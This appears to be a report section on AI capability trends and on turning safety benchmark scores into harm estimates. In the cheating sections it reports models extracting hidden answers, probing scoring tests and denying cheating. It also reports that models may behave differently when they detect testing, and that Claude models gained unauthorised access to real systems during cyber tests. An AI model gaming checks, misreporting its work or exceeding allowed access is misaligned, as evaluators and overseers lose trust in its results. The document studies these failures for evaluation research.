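METR has since added longer tasks. In its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and have become more difficult to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

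AISI has had a similar problem with cybersecurity tests. Its 2025 trends report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months, and in 2026 AISI found that newer models had exceeded this trend. AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company, and AISI then built harder ranges.

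AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards switched off, solved the hardest new range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every attempt. AISI sees this as a rapid advance since April, but the range cannot measure its size. As at the ends of the logistic curve, models that all succeed or all fail every time could still differ greatly in ability.

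### Whether growth has sped up again

On METR's separate set of tasks, the doubling time fell from about seven months to four in 2024, which supports the break that Ho and colleagues found in that year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found acceleration in three measures, but these focus on programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately targeted both areas, partly because a program can check the answers, which makes it easy to train a model by rewarding correct ones. A fourth measure, in which models write machine learning code without outside tools, showed no similar speed-up, though there was too little early data to rule one out. A forecaster who applied the faster rate to work that is hard to check would be assuming that progress there has sped up too, which these data don't show.

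The pace of progress may have changed again since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI is speeding up AI research there. Its central estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

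For example, a company might start at GPT-5's level in October 2025 and improve by about 1.4 units a year, twice the rate of 0.69. It would then reach 4.4, the score forecast for October 2028, around the beginning of 2027.

A trend can also break on one measure but not on another. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a break in OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows it. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. If so, a model could become much better at predicting the next word without a matching gain on tasks that take many steps.

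### Training for the test

A company can raise a score by training on similar tasks, even if the model improves little at anything else. Sarma and colleagues list this among the reasons benchmarks degrade. METR's time horizon is vulnerable to it because few tasks determine the result at any one time. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, a LessWrong discussion, includes a comment that only 14 tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range where most of the 2025 progress occurred. The commenter argues that training on cybersecurity contests and machine learning code would raise the horizon. This shows that the measure is easy to influence, but it doesn't show that any company set out to do so.

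One check is to compare the trend with results on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted ECI scores into time horizons and compared them with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

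Part of that gap comes from the conversion, which extends a formula well past the models used to fit it. Part probably comes from METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result. If the gap between tests and real work were constant, the doubling time would still be correct, and a forecaster could correct for the gap by dividing by 33. Naam's finding of slower growth is therefore the more serious objection, although it covers one company over four months.

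In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the organisation that produces the ECI. None of the models, including the two that top the index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Models that cheat on the test

Until recently, an evaluator could usually assume that a model that passed a test had solved the problem. METR (2026) could not assume this for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use for scoring. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts:

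| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon, hours | 95% interval, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | over 270 | beyond the reliable range |

None of these figures is clearly right. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with work it did not do, while counting it as a failure can underestimate a model that could have solved the task without cheating. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR did not consider any of the figures robust, and concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That was a reasonable judgement about one model, but because METR used the trend to interpret the result, the result cannot be used as evidence that the trend continues.

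AISI published a broader check in July 2026, covering five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. According to 茄子's *最新安全评估报告* (2026), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 percent), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8 percent. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task or looked for leaks in the testing software. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal every case. AISI says people check the runs behind its published capability results to make sure cheating has not affected them.

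Benchmark scores can be far too high when no one checks for cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks for the security company Dreadnode. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average but solved 26.1 percent of the tasks without cheating. Strict warnings cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more after a warning.

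Cheating distorts a trend most when it becomes more common. Suppose models solve 20 percent of tasks without cheating one year and 30 percent the next, while cheating rises from 10 to 37 percent of all passes. The pass rate would go from 22 to 48 percent, and a real gain of 10 points would look like a gain of 26. If cheating had stayed at 10 percent of passes, the apparent gain would have been 11 points.

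### Why robustness is harder to put on one scale

Ho and colleagues' method requires models that have been tested on several of the same benchmarks. Robustness benchmarks often lack such overlap. RobustBench covers image classifiers and AISI's experts attack chatbots, so the two sets of results have no models in common. The formula predicts scores using only the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, so adding five units to every capability and difficulty in one set would leave all its predicted scores unchanged. The data are therefore not enough to determine which set of models is more robust.

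More testing could fix the missing overlap, but the formula also gives each benchmark a single difficulty for all models. That suits a fixed list of mathematics questions but not an attack that adapts to its target, which is in effect a new test for each model and gets harder as attackers learn. A fixed list of attacks avoids this problem but saturates easily. For instance, FAR.AI's list produced no universal jailbreak for either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not show which was harder to break.

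A single number would also leave out more about robustness than it does about capability. Some image defences rank very differently when the images or attacks are unfamiliar. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors to describe eight safety benchmarks, using a method closely related to the Rosetta Stone model.

The expert time needed to find a jailbreak is the nearest equivalent to METR's time horizon, since both are measured in human working hours. But jailbreak times are harder to compare across models, because the experts become more skilled between tests, whereas METR can give old and new models the same task with the same human time assigned to it. To measure a trend in robustness, testers would have to keep older models available and attack them again with current methods.

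## From benchmark scores to the probability of harm

A benchmark score is a failure rate on a particular set of tests. The probability of harm also depends on how often similar situations arise in real use, what the failures lead to, and whether anything else stops them. Few safety benchmarks cover these factors, and the methods for estimating them are new and rely on assumptions that are hard to check.

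### What 210 safety benchmarks report

In January 2026, Ali, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They classified each one by the risks it tests for, how it quantifies them, and how it connects the result to real-world events. They judged the benchmarks by the standards of safety engineering, where engineers set a target probability for a dangerous failure and weight each kind of failure by its severity.

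They found three limitations, the first of which is narrow coverage. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 test for known problems with fixed triggers, such as a set list of jailbreak prompts, and another 33 explore risks that researchers anticipate but do not yet understand well. Only five cover failures, such as distribution shift, that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely appear in safety tests. Two test for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

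The second limitation is that 166 benchmarks (79 percent) rely mainly or only on the share of tests that a model passes or fails. A pass rate can count a rude remark and instructions for a weapon as equal failures. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. Some papers also call the failure rate a "probability" of unsafe behaviour, usually without a confidence interval. Ali and colleagues recommend the term "observed frequency" instead.

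Third, scores measure harm only indirectly. For example, halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm the model causes.

To bring scores closer to real risk, they propose the formula

*calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use*

The formula was tried on Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with prevalences taken from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8 percent of requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of hateful requests. Self-harm requests made up 0.05 percent of real queries and hateful requests 0.14 percent, so the formula gives about 11 harmful answers about self-harm and 69 hateful ones per million queries.

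Refusal rates for violence and sexual content were 80.6 and 84.8 percent. The published results for these two categories fit the formula only if their prevalences, 0.79 and 5.93 percent, are swapped. In either order, both categories produce more than 1,000 harmful answers per million queries, and the highest figure is at least 800 times the figure for self-harm. Four categories with refusal rates above 80 percent can therefore differ greatly in exposure.

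The formula estimates how often a model gives harmful answers, not how often people are harmed as a result. It assumes that the benchmark's requests resemble real ones in the same category. It also treats prevalence as fixed, although people who want help with violence might switch to a model with a reputation for giving it.

### No failures in 1,000 tests

For the most serious harms, developers hope to see no failures at all. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each use. The chance of no failures in 1,000 independent tests is *(1 − p)^1000*. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is compatible with a clean result at 95 percent confidence:

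*p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003*

That is 0.3 percent, or 300,000 failures in 100 million uses. When a large number of tests produces no failures, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

The 300,000 is an upper limit, not a prediction, and the true number could be zero. The best estimate depends on what the tester believed before the test. If the tester considered every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, the estimate would now be about 0.1 percent, or 100,000 failures. It would be far lower if the tester had good reason to think such failures are rare.

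A small set of tests will almost always miss very rare failures. If the true failure rate is one in a million, 1,000 tests will show no failures 99.9 percent of the time, but 100 million uses will produce about 100 failures. Lowering the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate to one in 100 million would take about 300 million tests without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and the scoring is perfect. If the 1,000 tests are 50 prompts with 20 rewordings each, and all the rewordings of a prompt give the same result, only 50 tests are independent and the limit rises to about 6 percent. If the automatic judge misses 24 percent of failures, as FAR.AI's did on average, the limit for 1,000 independent tests rises from 0.3 to 0.39 percent.

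### Severity, exposure and safeguards

The figure of 300,000 treats every use as if it were like the tests. If the tests consist of dangerous requests, the 0.3 percent applies only to dangerous requests, and most real uses are harmless. Some failures will be caught by other safeguards, and many of the rest will lead to nothing serious. A rough estimate multiplies these factors:

*serious harms = uses × dangerous share × failure rate × share that safeguards miss × share that cause serious harm*

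Here are four invented cases with the same failure rate of 0.3 percent and 100 million uses:

| Case | Dangerous share of uses, % | Missed by safeguards, % | Failures that cause serious harm, % | Expected serious harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Weaker safeguards | 0.1 | 50 | 1 | 1.5 |
| More dangerous requests | 1 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| All factors worse | 1 | 50 | 10 | 150 |

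The last case has 500 times as many expected harms as the first, although the model would have the same benchmark score in both. The severity of each harm also matters. An expected 0.3 harms might be acceptable if each one sends a person to hospital for a night, but not if each one starts an epidemic.

Multiplying the factors is valid only if each percentage applies to the cases left from the previous step. A filter that stops 90 percent of harmful answers in general may stop a far smaller share of those produced by a jailbreak, because a prompt that gets past the model may also get past the filter. Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse. The disclosure led Anthropic to raise its earlier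 assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

### When testing differs from use

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for inputs like those in the test. Suppose that 1 percent of real queries are of a kind missing from the test, and the model fails on half of them. Its failure rate in use is then at least 0.5 percent, which is above the 0.3 percent limit calculated from the test and amounts to at least 500,000 failures in 100 million uses. Running more of the same tests would lower the calculated limit without revealing these failures.

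Attackers make this worse by finding what the test left out and exploiting it repeatedly. A model may also act differently if it recognises that it is being evaluated, as researchers at Anthropic warn on the company's Alignment Science Blog. They looked for transcripts in which the model did not mention being tested, but acknowledge that this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of recognition. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind will make the estimated failure rate more precise, but it will still be too low for deployment.

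Models can also affect real systems during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

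The search for these incidents shows how much a failure rate depends on the denominator. Anthropic found the first three after scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have had internet access, a rate of one in 47,000. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four incidents in all, or one in 120 million. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for a closer review, so in most of them the model had little opportunity to reach a real system. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, because the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. The incidents were also not independent, since one outside partner had built all the tests involved.

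### Forecasting the worst query

A pass or fail result doesn't show how likely a model is to refuse the same query again, and that probability may differ greatly between two queries the model has refused once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, uses these probabilities to predict failures too rare to appear in a test.

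They start with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it will show a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get the instructions. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
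2. Convert it to a score, *ψ = −ln(−ln p)*, which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, *ln S = aψ + b*, where *S* is the share of queries that score above *ψ*.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in *n* would exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of unusually large observations, gives a reason to expect a straight line. The far tails of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel, *ln S* is roughly linear in *ψ*. Setting *S* to *1/n* gives *ψ = −(ln n + b)/a*. Since *a* is negative, *−ln p* shrinks by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

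For example, suppose the highest elicitation probability is about one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. The values of *−ln p* are 13.8 and 9.2, so the factor is 9.2/13.8, or two-thirds.

| Number of queries | *−ln p* | Highest elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
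| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly see no failures. But among 100,000 queries, one is forecast to cause a failure about once in 60 attempts, so someone who sent it 100 times would have an 81 percent chance of causing at least one.

The forecast in this example is also sensitive to a few queries. If the highest probability among the 1,000 queries had been one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 1 in 3,000 instead of 1 in 60. Fitting the line to ten queries instead of two reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

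Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability of any query. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when every query is sent once, *1 − Π(1 − p_i)*, where *p_i* is the elicitation probability of query *i*. Aggregate risk can be high even if each query is very unlikely to cause a failure. For example, 100,000 queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure give a 63 percent chance of at least one.

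### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote queries asking how to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. For most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than generating and judging many answers.

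The forecasts of worst-query risk, made by fitting a line to the highest scores, were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4, a factor of about 250. The line method came within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. If that figure and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these large misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

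Underestimates are the more dangerous errors, since they make a model look safer than it is. The new method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the bell curve. Its forecasts of behaviour frequency were off by an average of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the bell curve. For aggregate risk, its forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5.

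The specific sentence is a weak measure of danger because the same instructions can be worded in many ways. So in a smaller test, the team sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error in worst-query risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or 17 percentage points. The team also applied the method to multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. For these, they varied the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model. When no prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not, the average error was 14 percentage points, only slightly better than the 18 points from the bell curve.

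These results are good evidence that the highest probabilities often grow regularly as the number of queries increases, but they are weaker evidence about a product in use. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, whereas a popular model may answer billions of queries a day, and the trend could change before reaching that scale. The test and later queries also came from the same source, so the experiments did not examine what happens when users change or attackers adapt. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during use with recent queries, which would reduce the gap between testing and use but could still miss a sudden change.

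### Predicting how much a model helps its users

A harmful answer may add little to what a person could find with a search engine. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, therefore propose measuring uplift, the increase in what people can do with a model's help. They recommend testing people with ordinary tools, the model on its own, and people using the model. The uplift ratio is

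*U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it*

A ratio of 1 means that the model does not help. The ratio is infinite if people can do the task with the model but cannot do it at all without it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has made something possible that was not possible before.

Like a pass rate, the ratio isn't enough on its own to estimate harm. If a model raises the share of people who complete a task from 1 to 5 percent, the ratio is 5. If it raises the share from 40 to 80 percent, the ratio is only 2, but ten times as many additional people succeed. Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they use safer tasks that require similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that performance on a substitute task should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar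 tasks, which could still leave almost three-quarters unexplained.

Human trials can take months, and companies may release several models in that time. As an initial step, Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores with a regression:

*U ≈ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + β_nBM_n*

*BM₁* to *BM_n* are a model's benchmark scores, and the weights *β* come from earlier human trials. A developer would use the formula for minor new versions and run human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift exceeds a preset limit.

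This would make good use of expensive trials, but the formula needs results for many models. With trials of five models and scores on five benchmarks, we can usually find weights that fit the results exactly, even if they predict poorly for a sixth model. Scores on capability benchmarks also tend to rise together, so it is hard to tell which benchmarks deserve the weight.

Saturation is a more serious problem. Suppose that trials found uplift ratios of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 for models that scored 40, 60 and 80 percent on one benchmark. The fitted line, with a constant term added, is *U = 0.4 + 0.02BM*. A perfect score gives a ratio of 2.4, so the formula can never predict more than that, whatever the model can do. Vaccaro and colleagues use a ratio of 5 as an example of an effect large enough to matter for safety. Only the spot checks could reveal that a model had reached that level. Choosing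 some of them at random, and not just when the formula predicts high uplift, would make such a model easier to detect.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies must decide whether to use a model before these methods mature. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines tests with other evidence to assess the risk of catastrophe from the company's models. It covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

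One of the argument's eight main claims is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general, and unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Another is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. If "very unlikely" means 1 to 5 percent and "somewhat likely" means 60 to 80 percent, the chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail to prevent a catastrophe is 0.2 to 2 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, but a tenfold range would matter a great deal for a catastrophic risk.

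METR staff examined the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based partly on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

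The review was relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the company made no redactions and its feedback did not change their conclusions.

Their doubt about detection matters because passing a test is good evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would probably have failed it. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 models are dangerous and that a test wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. The table shows how likely a model is to be dangerous if the test does *not* flag it.

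| Share of dangerous models that the test flags, % | Chance that an unflagged model is dangerous, % |
|---|---|
| 90 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 |

In the last row, the test flags safe and dangerous models equally often, so passing it leaves the risk at the original 2 percent. The detection rate is hard to measure because nobody has a large collection of models known to be dangerous. Developers can train models to misbehave and see whether their tests catch them, but naturally occurring misalignment may look different.

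In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report about AI automating research and development. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but said that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Much of the problem was a survey of how staff used the model. The survey had a small sample and counted missing answers as negative ones. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

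Limited capability is a strong argument for safety while it lasts, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophe is safe whatever its goals. Benchmarks support this part of the case for safety best, but their support weakens as models improve. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and made poor choices in open-ended research. Once such weaknesses disappear, a claim of low risk will have to depend on safeguards and alignment, for which Jurkovic and colleagues found much weaker evidence.

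### Early warnings and risk estimates

An early warning can be useful without giving the probability of harm, and even if most alarms are false, as long as it comes before the danger. With the 90 percent detection rate in the table, for example, 116 of the 1,000 models would be flagged, and 98 of those would be false alarms. But a developer who investigated all 116 would find 18 of the 20 dangerous models without studying the other 884. Benchmarks suit this role because developers can easily run them on every new version, and a sudden rise in scores can be a good reason to start a human trial or tighten safeguards.

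METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) illustrates the difference between a warning and a risk estimate. METR, which had extensive access to non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are consistent because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

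Warnings also have weaknesses. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have already saturated. Companies also set their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. There may be good reasons for such changes, but a threshold offers less protection if the company can change it after seeing the results.

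The case against using benchmark scores as risk estimates is stronger. A failure rate of zero may only mean that the test was small or unrealistic, and a failure rate of 1 percent may be harmless or disastrous depending on exposure, safeguards and severity. More benchmarks do not supply those missing factors. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it had the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. It called the assessment preliminary even though it also used a questionnaire about the model's capabilities and the factors affecting Anthropic's control of it, an interview with an Anthropic staff member, past trends and a few tests of its own.
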